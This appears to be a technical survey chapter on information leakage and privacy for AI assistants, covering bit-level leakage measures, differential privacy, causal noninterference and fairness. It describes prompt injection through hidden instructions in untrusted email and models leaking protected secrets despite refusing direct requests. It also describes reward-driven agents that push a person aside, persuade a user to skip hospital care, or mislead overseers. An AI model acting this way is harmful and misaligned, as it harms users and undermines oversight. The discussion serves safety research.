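An assistant that must always name a free day leaks at least 0.32 bits, which is what the random assistant leaks. Any true reply rules out the day it names, so at most four days remain possible. The remaining uncertainty is then at most 2 bits, and the best guess succeeds at least a quarter of the time. The original assistant leaks more than this minimum.

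### Types as limits on flow

FIDES uses capacity, the amount of information a value can carry, to decide when to relax its rules. When its main model queries the isolated second model about a document, it can specify the answer's format, which the software then enforces. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes how FIDES adds the answer's type to its label and orders the types by capacity. A yes-or-no value ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text, whose capacity is unlimited.

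The paper's example concerns integrity. A yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted email keeps its untrusted label, but a policy may still let it affect an important action because its influence is at most one bit. An attacker who has hidden instructions in the email can flip the answer but cannot use it to supply a bank account number. This limit improves safety if the question is whether the email mentions an invoice, but if the question is whether to pay the invoice, the attacker only needs to flip the answer.

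The same types can limit how much secret information is released. A choice among five weekdays carries at most 2.32 bits, but that is enough to identify Ana's day exactly. The type also does not limit what the agent's later actions reveal. Ten visible choices among four tools could carry up to 20 bits.

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) applies a similar limit to messages between agents. If software reduces every message to one of *K* standard forms, each message leaks at most log₂ *K* bits. The paper warns that a short list of forms does not by itself prevent leakage, and gives a tighter bound for agents that rarely let private data affect their choice. Suppose the message is the one that the task's own data would dictate, except with probability ε. The leakage about other private data is then at most

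*h*(ε) + ε log₂ (*K* − 1),

where *h*(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. With five forms and an exception rate of 1%, the bound is about 0.1 bits. An agent registering someone for an event could meet it by almost always choosing the general option. Ana's assistant could not, because the right answer depends on her secret.

### Graded labels

Types limit an answer in advance. A more ambitious proposal is to label each output with how much it reveals about each input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests such "soft" labels as one remedy for the needless restrictions that the join rule causes. The label on the note about the broken printer would then record that the note reveals almost nothing about Ana's calendar.

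*GIF* observes that the existing theory does not specify how labels should pass through a language model. An analyst can calculate a small program's leakage in bits by listing its outputs and their probabilities, but a tester has to estimate a model's leakage from samples. The estimate depends on how well the tester's method detects leaked information in those samples.

### Measured leakage in language models

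*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) estimated leakage in bits for eight commercial models. The researchers put a random number in each model's context, told the model to keep it secret, and then gave the model ordinary, unrelated requests. All eight models refused every direct request for the number. The researchers then trained small decoders to recover the number from the models' harmless answers, and tested the decoders on held-out answers.

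A two-digit secret has 6.64 bits of uncertainty. In the best results across prompts and decoders, 2.06 bits remained for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.54 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet the decoders recovered every two-digit secret from both models, which in Smith's terms is a leak of the full 6.64 bits. The two measures differ because remaining uncertainty also depends on the decoder's confidence, and a decoder can guess correctly without being certain. Longer secrets were harder to recover. With four digits, the best exact recovery rate was 82%, from Opus, while Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked no more than chance.

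Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to suppression, in which a model systematically avoids the value it must protect. On Opus, a decoder identified 5.4% of digits correctly when the secrecy instruction was one terse line and 64.3% when it was a detailed policy, compared with 10% by chance. The attack requires that the observer know the length of the secret and that the instructions single out the protected value. An instruction to Ana's assistant never to mention Wednesday would meet the second condition.

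In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) found avoidance in prose as well. They gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then saw a word and two stories, and had to pick the story written with that word as its secret. The word never appeared in the stories, yet Llama 4 picked correctly 79.3% of the time, against 50% by chance. That is a min-entropy leakage of about 0.67 bits out of a possible 1.

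When told to avoid every theme connected with the word, the models steered their stories away from it, which pushed most guessing accuracies below chance. For GPT-5.4, accuracy fell from 41.9% to 8.8%. Someone who knows this tendency can reverse the guesses and be right 91.2% of the time, so the stronger instruction raised the leakage from about 0.22 bits to 0.87. But it made the exact word harder to name without a list of candidates. Across the models, guessers given up to 20 tries named it in 2 of 210 trials, down from 45.

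Short jokes showed no leakage in the same test, which Holtzman and West explain by the models' habit of repeating stock jokes. But these jokes may still leak information. Opus told one joke for 11 of the 15 secret words and another for the remaining four. If that pattern is stable, anyone who knows it can guess the word from the joke with probability 2/15 instead of 1/15, which is 1 bit of leakage by Smith's measure. The guesser missed this because it did not know which words went with which joke, so the test does not rule out leakage to a reader who does.

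Some tasks, like Ana's, require some leakage. In *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026), a model writes a clue to show a partner that it knows a secret word, without giving the word away to an outsider who has a list of up to 12 candidates. Usefulness depends on whether the partner recognises the clue. Leakage is the outsider's chance of guessing the word, rescaled so that a random guess scores 0 and certainty scores 100. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.4 for usefulness and 69.2 for leakage, while people scored 91.3 and 33.8. With 12 candidates, the outsider would have roughly a 72% chance of guessing the word from Opus's clues and 39% from people's. Older language models played both partner and outsider, and their guesses as outsiders matched the most common human guess on only two-thirds of a sample. Still, the gap suggests that the models' clues reveal much more than the task needs.

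### Bits as a specification

A limit in bits is more useful for comparing agents than as a rule about what an agent may reveal. One difficulty is that a secret can be short. Suppose the employer asks whether Ana has a serious illness that affects one person in a hundred. A truthful yes or no reveals the whole secret. But an observer who knew only the general rate was already 99% sure that she was well, so the answer leaks 0.08 bits on average by Shannon's measure and 0.015 by min-entropy. By either measure, telling the employer Ana's first free day counts as a leak many times larger than disclosing whether she is seriously ill.

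Capacity is 1 bit for both the illness question and the first free day, but a gain function can account for the difference in seriousness. If the employer gains 99 times as much from correctly identifying an illness as from correctly confirming good health, the answer leaks 1 bit even with the one-in-a-hundred prior. Someone has to choose the weight of 99, so the figure in bits mostly reflects that person's judgement of the harm.

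The prior is also a problem for Ana's appointment. A designer may assume five equally likely days, while the employer knows that the clinic opens only on Mondays and Tuesdays. The original assistant's reply then leaks 1 bit, which is within the capacity limit but enough to reveal the day for certain. The limit holds whatever the observer knows, but the protection it gives depends on how much of the secret the observer has left to learn. Smith's paper mentions a framework by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider that allows for observers with mistaken beliefs, but a designer would have to know those beliefs.

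The figure also leaves out who receives the information. If the hospital's receptionist, the friend driving Ana there and her manager start with the same prior, the same message leaks the same number of bits to each. Ana wants the receptionist and the friend to know the day. A separate limit for each recipient could express this, but the limits would come from her wishes about who should know what, which labels were meant to record.

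Small leaks also add up over a long deployment. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use the chain rule of information theory to show that *N* answers together leak at most *N* times the most that any one answer can leak. In their experiments on seven models, the number of questions an adaptive attacker needed was nearly inversely proportional to the information each answer leaked. At 0.01 bits per action, an agent could reveal up to 33 bits in 3,300 actions, enough to identify one person among eight billion, though the total would be lower if some actions revealed the same information.

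Repeated questions can change which of Ana's two assistants leaks more. If the employer asks the same question again, the assistant that names her first free day gives the same reply, so its leakage stays at 0.72 bits. The random assistant picks again each time, and each new day it names rules out another possibility. It leaks less than the first assistant after one answer, but after three it has leaked 0.93 bits on average. Choosing at random once and repeating that choice would hold its leakage at 0.32 bits, provided it recognises the repeated question.

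An agent can also keep a running total of its leakage. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) does this for a system in which a small local model handles private documents and a cloud model helps with the answer. Its ledger uses nats, each about 1.44 bits, and recorded 10 nats, or about 14 bits, for the median answer. A cap of 16 nats preserved much of the benefit on a question-answering test, but according to the paper it is too loose to protect a short secret. It allows about 23 bits, ten times the uncertainty about Ana's day. A cap low enough to protect the day would be far below the 14 bits recorded for the median answer.

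## Differential privacy as a weakened noninterference

Most measures of leakage in bits depend on what the observer believed beforehand, which the designer rarely knows. Differential privacy, however, is a property of the system alone. It limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Its inventors designed it for databases about many people, partly in response to the 2003 results on reconstruction. Engineers now also use it to train language models on private text.

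### The definition

In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, introduced the idea under the name ε-indistinguishability. Take a program *M* that computes a partly random output from a database with one record per person. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of outputs,

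Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

Here exp(ε) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power ε. At ε = 0.1, a change in Ana's record can make an output at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 1, it can make an output at most about 2.72 times as likely, and at ε = 10, about 22,000 times as likely. Because *D* and *D*′ can swap places, the same factor limits how much less likely an output can become.

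At ε = 0 the factor is 1, so changing Ana's record changes no probability. This is probabilistic noninterference with her record as the high input, everyone else's records as the low inputs and the output as low. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, state that differential privacy and probabilistic noninterference are identical at ε = 0. But differential privacy protects every record, and changing one record at a time can turn any database into any other, so at ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the database. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in the textbook chapter *Differential Privacy*, describe the result as perfect privacy with no utility.

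Differential privacy limits the ratio of two probabilities, whereas the tolerance in *PACE* limits their difference. Dwork and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a hospital with 1,000 patients that publishes one complete record, chosen at random. Changing Ana's record changes the probability of any output by at most 1/1,000, so the hospital meets a tolerance of 0.001 even though every release exposes a patient. The hospital fails differential privacy for every ε, because Ana's true record is published with probability 1/1,000 if it is in the database and probability 0 if it is not.

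To satisfy the definition, Dwork and colleagues work out a question's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the true answer. They then add random noise from the Laplace distribution, with a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. Suppose the hospital publishes the number of patients with appointments on Wednesday. One patient can change this count by at most 1, so the scale is 1/ε. The probability of the noise falls by a factor of exp(ε) with each unit of distance from zero, so changing the true count by 1 changes the probability of any published figure by at most that factor. At ε = 1, the published figure is within 3 of the truth 95% of the time, a small error for a count of 200.

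### Budgets, groups and later use

Differential privacy has a composition rule for repeated questions. If one answer is ε₁-differentially private and another is ε₂-differentially private, the two together are (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private, because the probability ratios multiply. Dwork and colleagues proved that their method can protect a whole series of answers even if the questioner chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. They describe ε as a privacy budget, and the server refuses any question that would exceed it. The refusal reveals nothing about the data because it depends only on the questions, which the questioner already knows.

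Noise also defeats the tracker that exposed Dodd's salary. Suppose no salary at the college can exceed $30,000, so one person can change a total by at most that much. At ε = 1, the database adds noise with a scale of $30,000 to each total. The difference between the two totals, which revealed her $15,000 salary, now has a standard deviation of $60,000, and the two answers together use a privacy budget of 2. But the noise makes the totals useless, since the five women together earn only $90,000. At a university with 12,000 employees, the same noise would barely affect the total payroll.

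Group privacy extends the guarantee to databases that differ in *k* records, with a factor of at most exp(*k*ε). If the hospital's database has one record per appointment and Ana has had ten appointments, the bound for her whole history is exp(10ε) rather than the advertised exp(ε). The same rule limits how small ε can usefully be. With *n* records and an ε far below 1/*n*, even replacing the whole database changes the probabilities by a factor close to 1, so the answers contain almost nothing about the data.

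Differential privacy also survives post-processing, meaning that no computation on the output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. Fioretto and colleagues emphasise that this holds regardless of computing power or outside information, including information that does not exist yet.

These properties suit learned systems. If a company trains a model privately, the weights are the output, and everything the model later writes is post-processing of the weights. The company uses its privacy budget once, during training, instead of on every answer. Nobody has to understand how the weights store information, which is where label tracking failed. But the guarantee covers only the training data. If Ana's assistant reads her calendar while it works, private training does not protect the calendar.

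### One person's secret

The simplest private method, randomised response, predates the definition of differential privacy. Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. In a version described by Fioretto and colleagues, each respondent secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Each respondent therefore gives the true answer with probability three-quarters and can deny any answer. If nobody had the property asked about, about 250 of 1,000 respondents would say "yes", and each person who has it adds half a "yes" on average. If 400 say "yes", the estimate is therefore that about 300 people have the property, with a standard error of about 27.

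For a chosen ε, a respondent gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question with probability exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)). If the employer asks whether Ana is free on Monday, her assistant can use this method to answer correctly with probability 0.73 at ε = 1 and 0.95 at ε = 3. When there are *k* possible answers, *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) gives the probability of the true one as exp(ε)/(*k* − 1 + exp(ε)). If the employer asks which of the five days the appointment is on, the assistant names the right day with probability 0.40 at ε = 1 and 0.83 at ε = 3.

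The employer wants the name of a free day, and the definition conflicts with that task. An assistant that never double-books Ana replies "Monday" with probability zero when her appointment is on Monday. Differential privacy then requires that probability to also be zero when her appointment is on any other day, whatever ε is. The same applies to every other day the assistant could name, so it can't name any day.

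The assistant does best to name the day of Ana's appointment with probability 1/(1 + 4 exp(ε)), and each free day exp(ε) times as often. It then double-books her about 8% of the time at ε = 1 and about 1% at ε = 3. In return, the employer's chance of guessing the day of the appointment after one reply is 23% at ε = 1, compared with 25% for an assistant that picks one of her free days at random and never double-books her.

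A looser version of the definition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The random assistant that is never wrong satisfies this version only if δ is at least 1/4, however large ε is. This is the same figure as under the tolerance in *PACE*. Fioretto and colleagues advise a δ much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

Repeated questions weaken the guarantee. If the assistant answers ten times whether Ana is free on Monday, with fresh randomness at ε = 1 each time, composition guarantees only ε = 10. Ten answers of "no" are about 22,000 times as likely if she is busy as if she is free. Overall, an employer who goes with the majority of the ten answers, and flips a coin for a tie, will be right about 94% of the time. The assistant could keep ε at 1 by giving the same noisy answer every time, but that answer would have a more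 than one-in-four chance of being wrong.

The survey worked because the errors of 1,000 people largely cancelled out. Ana's assistant has only one person's data, so it can't average out the errors. Differential privacy therefore suits the hospital when it publishes how many patients come on Wednesdays, or an AI company that wants to know what its users ask about. It does not suit an assistant acting for one person, because the recipient needs an accurate fact about that person, and differential privacy is meant to blur such facts.

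### Private training of language models

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. Each step computes a gradient for every example in a batch, which is the change in the weights that would most improve the model on that example. DP-SGD, the usual private method, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, sums the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to that length, and moves the weights by the result. The shortening, known as clipping, limits the influence of any one example, and the noise makes the remaining influence hard to detect.

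*VaultGemma* (2025) is Google's report on a one-billion-parameter model of the same name that was trained with this process from the start. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 examples, because a larger batch spreads the same noise over more gradients. Google Research announced the model as the largest open model trained this way, and Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) used it as their example of private pre-training in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*.

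The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. An ε of 2 is strict by the standards of language models, but the δ is weaker. The training data contains 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences, so δ is about one divided by the number of sequences. A mechanism that published one training sequence at random would satisfy a δ of that size. DP-SGD does not fail in that way, but the values of ε and δ alone do not rule out such a failure.

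The unit of protection matters more for someone like Ana, because the guarantee covers a sequence of text, not a person. Google sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate. If a letter about Ana's illness appears in seven sequences, group privacy gives it only ε = 14, a factor of about 1.2 million. A patient who wrote about her treatment in fifty posts would have even weaker protection.

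Private training also costs quality. The table gives scores on three standard tests for VaultGemma, its non-private counterpart and a similar-sized model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

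*VaultGemma* puts the gap at roughly five years of progress in non-private models. The paper also tests memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checking whether it continues with the next 50. The test detected no memorised passages in VaultGemma, but it found some in every non-private Gemma model.

The largest gap is in recalling facts, as the definition would suggest. A model that barely changes when one sequence changes cannot learn a fact that appears in only one sequence. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles that did not exist when it was first trained, then had it write articles from the titles alone. On AI topics, an automated checker judged 32.9% of the claims correct before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Fine-tuning at ε = 8 therefore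 produced no measurable gain. Human checkers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles, so the model was not simply leaving out facts it had not learned. Noise flattens the model's probabilities over the next word, making wrong words more likely. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times in the training data before a private model learned it.

Companies can also limit differential privacy to fine-tuning an existing model on their own data. Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presents a workflow for this, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the idea to code completion. *VaultGemma* warns that this approach leaves the original training data unprotected, so calling the finished model private can mislead the people that data came from.

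### Noise at answer time

An assistant also reads private data while it works, and some researchers add noise at that point instead. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds it to the similarity scores that a system uses to choose which stored documents a model reads before answering. In one test with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, accuracy was 55.5% without noise and 39% to 40% for ε between 1 and 10. The accuracy with noise was lower than the 46% the paper reports for its baseline. It recovered to between 52% and 55% only at ε = 100, where the permitted factor has 44 digits and the guarantee is too weak to matter in practice. Even a strict guarantee for the scores would not hide the text of a document that the model reads and quotes.

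Other methods add noise to the text before it leaves the user's device. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) adds it to the characters of a prompt, while *DP-MIND* (2026) perturbs long documents and repairs the damage afterwards on a trusted local machine. Privacy budgets run out quickly in text because every character or word uses some. If a device applies randomised response to each letter of a 26-letter alphabet, a letter stays unchanged about 10% of the time at ε = 1 per letter. At ε = 5 it stays unchanged 86% of the time, but the eight letters of "oncology" then use a total of 40.

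These methods could keep Ana's calendar from the company that runs the model, but they do not change what a useful reply reveals to her employer.

### What counts as one record in text

Differential privacy assumes that someone has divided the data into records and knows whose record each one is. A table of salaries is already divided this way, but text is not. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that differential privacy makes narrow assumptions that do not match the breadth of language or of privacy as a social norm. Treating each sequence of 1,024 tokens as a record is convenient for computation, but these sequences do not correspond to people. Treating everything one user has written as a single record would be better, but if twenty friends mention Ana's illness in their messages, her secret is in twenty other people's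 records.

Social networks have the same difficulty. In an example from Kifer and Machanavajjhala, which Tschantz, Sen and Datta discuss, Bob joins a network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends. Deleting Bob's account and his own links would leave that friendship as evidence that he had been there. To protect him fully, his record would have to include everything that happened because he joined.

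Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that people produced explicitly for public use. This would remove most private messages from the training data but would not stop a model from inferring things about Ana from her public posts.

### Correlated records

A related objection is that differential privacy can fail to hide a person's data when other people's records resemble theirs. Suppose a company doctor publishes how many of the ten people in Ana's team have an infection, adding noise calibrated to ε = 1. The infection is so contagious that either everyone has it or nobody does. Changing Ana's record alone changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most 2.72, so the release is differentially private. But the true count is either 0 or 10, so anyone who sees a published figure of 9.6 can be practically certain that Ana is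 infected.

In his lecture *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, Machanavajjhala (2012) draws on joint work with Kifer and treats such correlations as a reason to design privacy definitions for particular domains. Their 2011 "no free lunch" result was that no method can provide both privacy and useful answers without some assumption about how the data arose. In 2012 they introduced a framework called Pufferfish. Its user lists pairs of statements that an observer should not be able to tell apart, such as "Ana is infected" and "Ana is not infected", and every plausible account of how the data arose. A release satisfies Pufferfish if, for each pair and under each account, it changes the odds between the two statements by a factor of at most exp(ε).

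If the list includes an infection that spreads to the whole team, the doctor needs noise with a scale of 10, not 1. The count for one team is then worthless, though a count for a company of 10,000 people would still be useful. Pufferfish also fits Ana's calendar better in one respect, because it protects facts rather than records. But someone has to write the list, and the guarantee doesn't cover an account that nobody thought of. The framework also gives no guarantee for the assistant that never double-books her, because ruling out a day completely changes the odds by an infinite factor.

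### Effects and inferences

Tschantz, Sen and Datta argue that differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the output, not what people can infer from it. They therefore reject the conclusion, which some researchers drew from such examples, that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records or an observer who already knows every record but one. They imagine an experimenter who sets one person's record by hand and leaves all the others alone, and they prove that a program is ε-differentially private exactly when, for every possible population, such a change alters the probability of any output by a factor of at most exp(ε). In the infected team, changing Ana's record but not her colleagues' would move the count by only 1. The extra assumptions are needed only for the stronger guarantee that the output reveals little about her.

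The distinction also separates a record from the fact it describes. In another of their examples, Ada and her son Byron take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Changing Ada's record affects the result by at most ε. Changing her genes could affect it by 2ε, because Byron might inherit the change and his record would then differ too. They borrow the computer scientist Frank McSherry's distinction between secrets "from you", which differential privacy protects, and secrets "about you", which it may not protect.

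Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, showed that no privacy definition can protect all secrets about a person and still allow useful statistics, because an observer with the right background knowledge can always learn something sensitive from a useful release. For example, someone who knows that Ana earns $2,000 more than the average nurse in her city learns her salary when a survey publishes the average, even if Ana never took part.

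Differential privacy does ensure that an observer will reach nearly the same conclusions about Ana whether or not she contributes her record. This helps someone decide whether to join a study, but it is less reassuring when the study itself is the threat. Tschantz, Sen and Datta give the example of a neural network, from work by Wang and Kosinski, that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If the network were trained with differential privacy, each participant's photograph would make almost no difference to it. Refusing to take part would therefore protect nobody, since the network would work just as well on photographs of people who refused. Those who objected would have to persuade the other participants to refuse too.

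## Causal versions: which influence, and along which path

Differential privacy limits how strongly one person's record can influence an output, regardless of the route, but Ana cares about the route. She accepts that her diagnosis affects which day her assistant offers, because it determines when she has to be at the hospital, but she does not want it to affect the tone of the message. Causal models can express this difference because they represent each route separately.

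### Interference as a causal effect

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and some background factors. Suppose Ana's clinic sees patients with a serious diagnosis on Monday and patients with a minor one on Wednesday, or a day later if they book late. To find out what would happen if Ana's diagnosis were minor, an analyst replaces the equation for the diagnosis with the constant "minor" and solves the remaining equations again. Pearl calls this replacement an intervention. The result can differ from what a comparison with patients who do have minor diagnoses would show, since those patients may differ from Ana in other ways.

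Tschantz and colleagues used such models to prove that noninterference is a causal claim. They turned the machine from their definition into a causal model with variables for the high input, low input and low output at each step. They then proved that a system has interference exactly when, for some fixed sequence of low inputs, the high inputs have an effect on the low outputs, meaning that two different settings of the high inputs give the low outputs different probabilities.

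The theorem lets outsiders use the methods of experimental science. An outsider who cannot inspect or reset a system cannot test for interference with certainty. Medical researchers face a similar difficulty because one mouse cannot both receive a drug and go without it, so they give the drug to a random half of a large group and compare the halves. Tschantz and colleagues studied Google's advertisements in the same way, with fresh browsers instead of mice. Scripts made some browsers behave like visitors with a particular interest, then recorded the ads each browser received.

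The browsers affected one another. In one experiment, a browser that had visited car websites collected ads either alone or alongside seven others. Over ten rounds, the browsers that ran alone received 37 different ads, and those that ran alongside others received 25. Three repetitions gave the same pattern. Tschantz and colleagues therefore recommend permutation tests, which do not assume that the browsers are independent.

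Such a test would work on Ana's assistant too. Suppose a tester opens ten accounts and puts a letter with a serious diagnosis in five of them, chosen at random, and a letter with a minor diagnosis in the rest. Everything else is the same. The tester asks each account for a free day, and all five replies from the first group contain an apology, while none from the second do. There are 252 ways to choose five accounts from ten, so if the diagnosis had no influence, the five apologies would all fall in the first group with a probability of 1/252, or 0.4%.

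These experiments can find influences that nobody would guess from the output. Tschantz and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a profile of a gay man received many more ads for nursing schools. These ads don't refer to sexual orientation, so a visitor who responds to one could unknowingly reveal his orientation to the school.

A positive result does not show where the influence occurred. Google might have used the profile itself, or passed it to an advertiser that then changed its bids. The experiment tests Google together with its advertisers, which may be enough for the visitor but not for a regulator who wants to know which company is responsible. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Tschantz and colleagues left detecting noninterference to future work.

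### Counterfactual fairness

Researchers who study fairness in automated decisions arrived at a similar condition. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let *A* be the protected attribute, such as race, *X* the other observed facts about the person, and *Ŷ*(*a*) the decision after an intervention sets *A* to *a*. For every person with *X* = *x* and *A* = *a*, every decision *y* and every other possible value *a*′, fairness requires

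*P*(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *x*, *a*) = *P*(*Ŷ*(*a*′) = *y* | *x*, *a*).

Computing the right-hand side takes three steps. Suppose Ana has a serious diagnosis and a Tuesday appointment. The analyst first infers the background factors from these facts, in this case that she booked late. Next, the analyst sets the diagnosis to "minor". Finally, the analyst solves the equations again with the late booking unchanged, and finds that her appointment would have been on Thursday.

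The protected attribute corresponds to the high input and the decision to the low output. If the attribute has no influence on the other facts, those facts correspond to low inputs and stay fixed, and counterfactual fairness amounts to noninterference. If the attribute does influence them, noninterference still holds them fixed, while counterfactual fairness lets them change as they would if the attribute were different.

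The agent that worked out Ana's illness from her public posts satisfies noninterference but fails counterfactual fairness. If she had been well, her posts would have been different, and so would the agent's report about her.

A system's decisions can be unfair in this sense even if the attribute is hidden from it. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges people of that race, even if it never learns anyone's race. If the relationships are linear, an insurer that uses both colour and race avoids this, because it can subtract the part of the colour preference that race explains. Similarly, if Ana writes tersely when she is unwell and her assistant imitates her style, the assistant could need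 her diagnosis to correct for the terseness.

Kusner and colleagues proved that a decision is fair if it depends only on facts that the protected attribute does not influence. Using only such facts is the simplest way to meet the condition, but it is useless for scheduling. Ana's diagnosis affects her appointment, which affects her calendar, so the assistant would have to ignore the calendar.

### Influence along a single path

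Path-specific versions of the condition permit some of the influence. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) uses the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. Chiappa and Gillam do not consider gender's influence through the choice of department unfair. They would forbid only influence along unfair paths.

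In 2001, Pearl defined the effect of a cause along a chosen set of paths. The analyst changes the cause, passes the new value along the chosen paths, and keeps the original value on every other path. In Ana's case, one path runs from her diagnosis through her appointment day to the reply, and another runs from her diagnosis through the assistant's wording to the reply. Suppose she booked on time and the assistant becomes apologetic when it reads about a serious diagnosis. The table gives its reply for each combination of diagnoses on the two paths.

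| Diagnosis on the appointment path | Diagnosis on the wording path | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| minor | minor | "Monday works well for Ana." |
| serious | minor | "Tuesday works well for Ana." |
| minor | serious | "I'm sorry, Ana can only manage Monday." |
| serious | serious | "I'm sorry, Ana can only manage Tuesday." |

Ana permits the change from "Monday works well" to "Tuesday works well". She forbids the change from "Monday works well" to "I'm sorry, Ana can only manage Monday", which comes from the wording path alone. If an assistant always writes "Ana's first free day is" and fills in the day, there is no effect along the wording path, so the assistant meets her rule, although it would violate noninterference.

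Her rule restricts the path the information takes, but not what the employer can infer. In this example, the permitted path reveals the whole secret. The reply "Tuesday" implies that the appointment is on Monday, when this clinic sees only serious cases that booked on time. An employer who knows this learns the diagnosis from a neutral reply.

The rule also permits the assistant to write "Ana is at the hospital on Monday", because that information reaches the reply through the appointment day. To prevent this, Ana could add a variable, her first free day, between the appointment and the reply, and permit only influence that passes through it. The rule then works much like delimited release with her first free day as the licensed expression.

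Chiappa and Gillam propose a way to enforce such rules without discarding useful data. Their method estimates what each affected variable would have been if the attribute had taken a baseline value along the unfair paths, and bases the decision on these corrected values. Ana's assistant could similarly draft its sentence as if her diagnosis were minor, then insert her real free day. Secure multi-execution also builds a counterfactual into the system, but its low copy replaces every secret with a default value, including her free day, so it would get the day wrong.

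### Training an agent to ignore a path

The agent can also influence the person. Suppose developers train Ana's assistant by rewarding it for every meeting she attends. It could get more reward by persuading her to skip the hospital for a meeting.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove that gain. It calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are one example, since designers may have no right to decide which beliefs the agent should encourage. In a causal diagram with one decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its action through that variable to its reward. The paper proposes cutting that path when calculating the reward, without changing the world itself.

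Let *Z* be the delicate variable and *Z*(*a*) the value it takes after the agent's action *a*. Let *U*(*a*, *z*) be the total reward for action *a* if the delicate variable has the value *z*. Ordinary training looks for the action that maximises *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)). The path-specific objective instead maximises

*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)),

where *ā* is a default action. *Z*(*ā*) is the same whichever action the agent chooses, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. For Ana's assistant, the calculation would assume that she keeps her appointment, as she would have done without any persuasion. Designers can estimate *Z*(*ā*) by simulating a trusted default policy, by forecasting how the variable usually changes, or by leaving it at its present value.

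Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With the person's position as the delicate variable, training scores the short way as if the person were still there, so that route earns nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent then takes the short way, which Farquhar and colleagues consider the right behaviour in many cases. But the agent also has no reason to pull the person out.

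Their second test simulated a recommendation system. Users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them, and a selection process repeatedly copied the most successful recommenders. Treating users' preferences as the delicate variable slowed but did not stop the drift in those preferences, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Some drift occurred even when the system chose articles at random.

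Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if the agent's unmotivated behaviour does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and acknowledge that it is hard to prove. Noninterference is stricter, because it also forbids side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects control incentives to intention by proving that, under its definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to something the agent values. So an assistant with a path-specific objective would not intend to change Ana's mind about her treatment, but it might still do so.

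### Cutting off later rewards

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind present a training method that does not need a list of delicate variables. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its actions, and each action also gets credit for rewards that come later. Their method gives credit only for the immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. They proved that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

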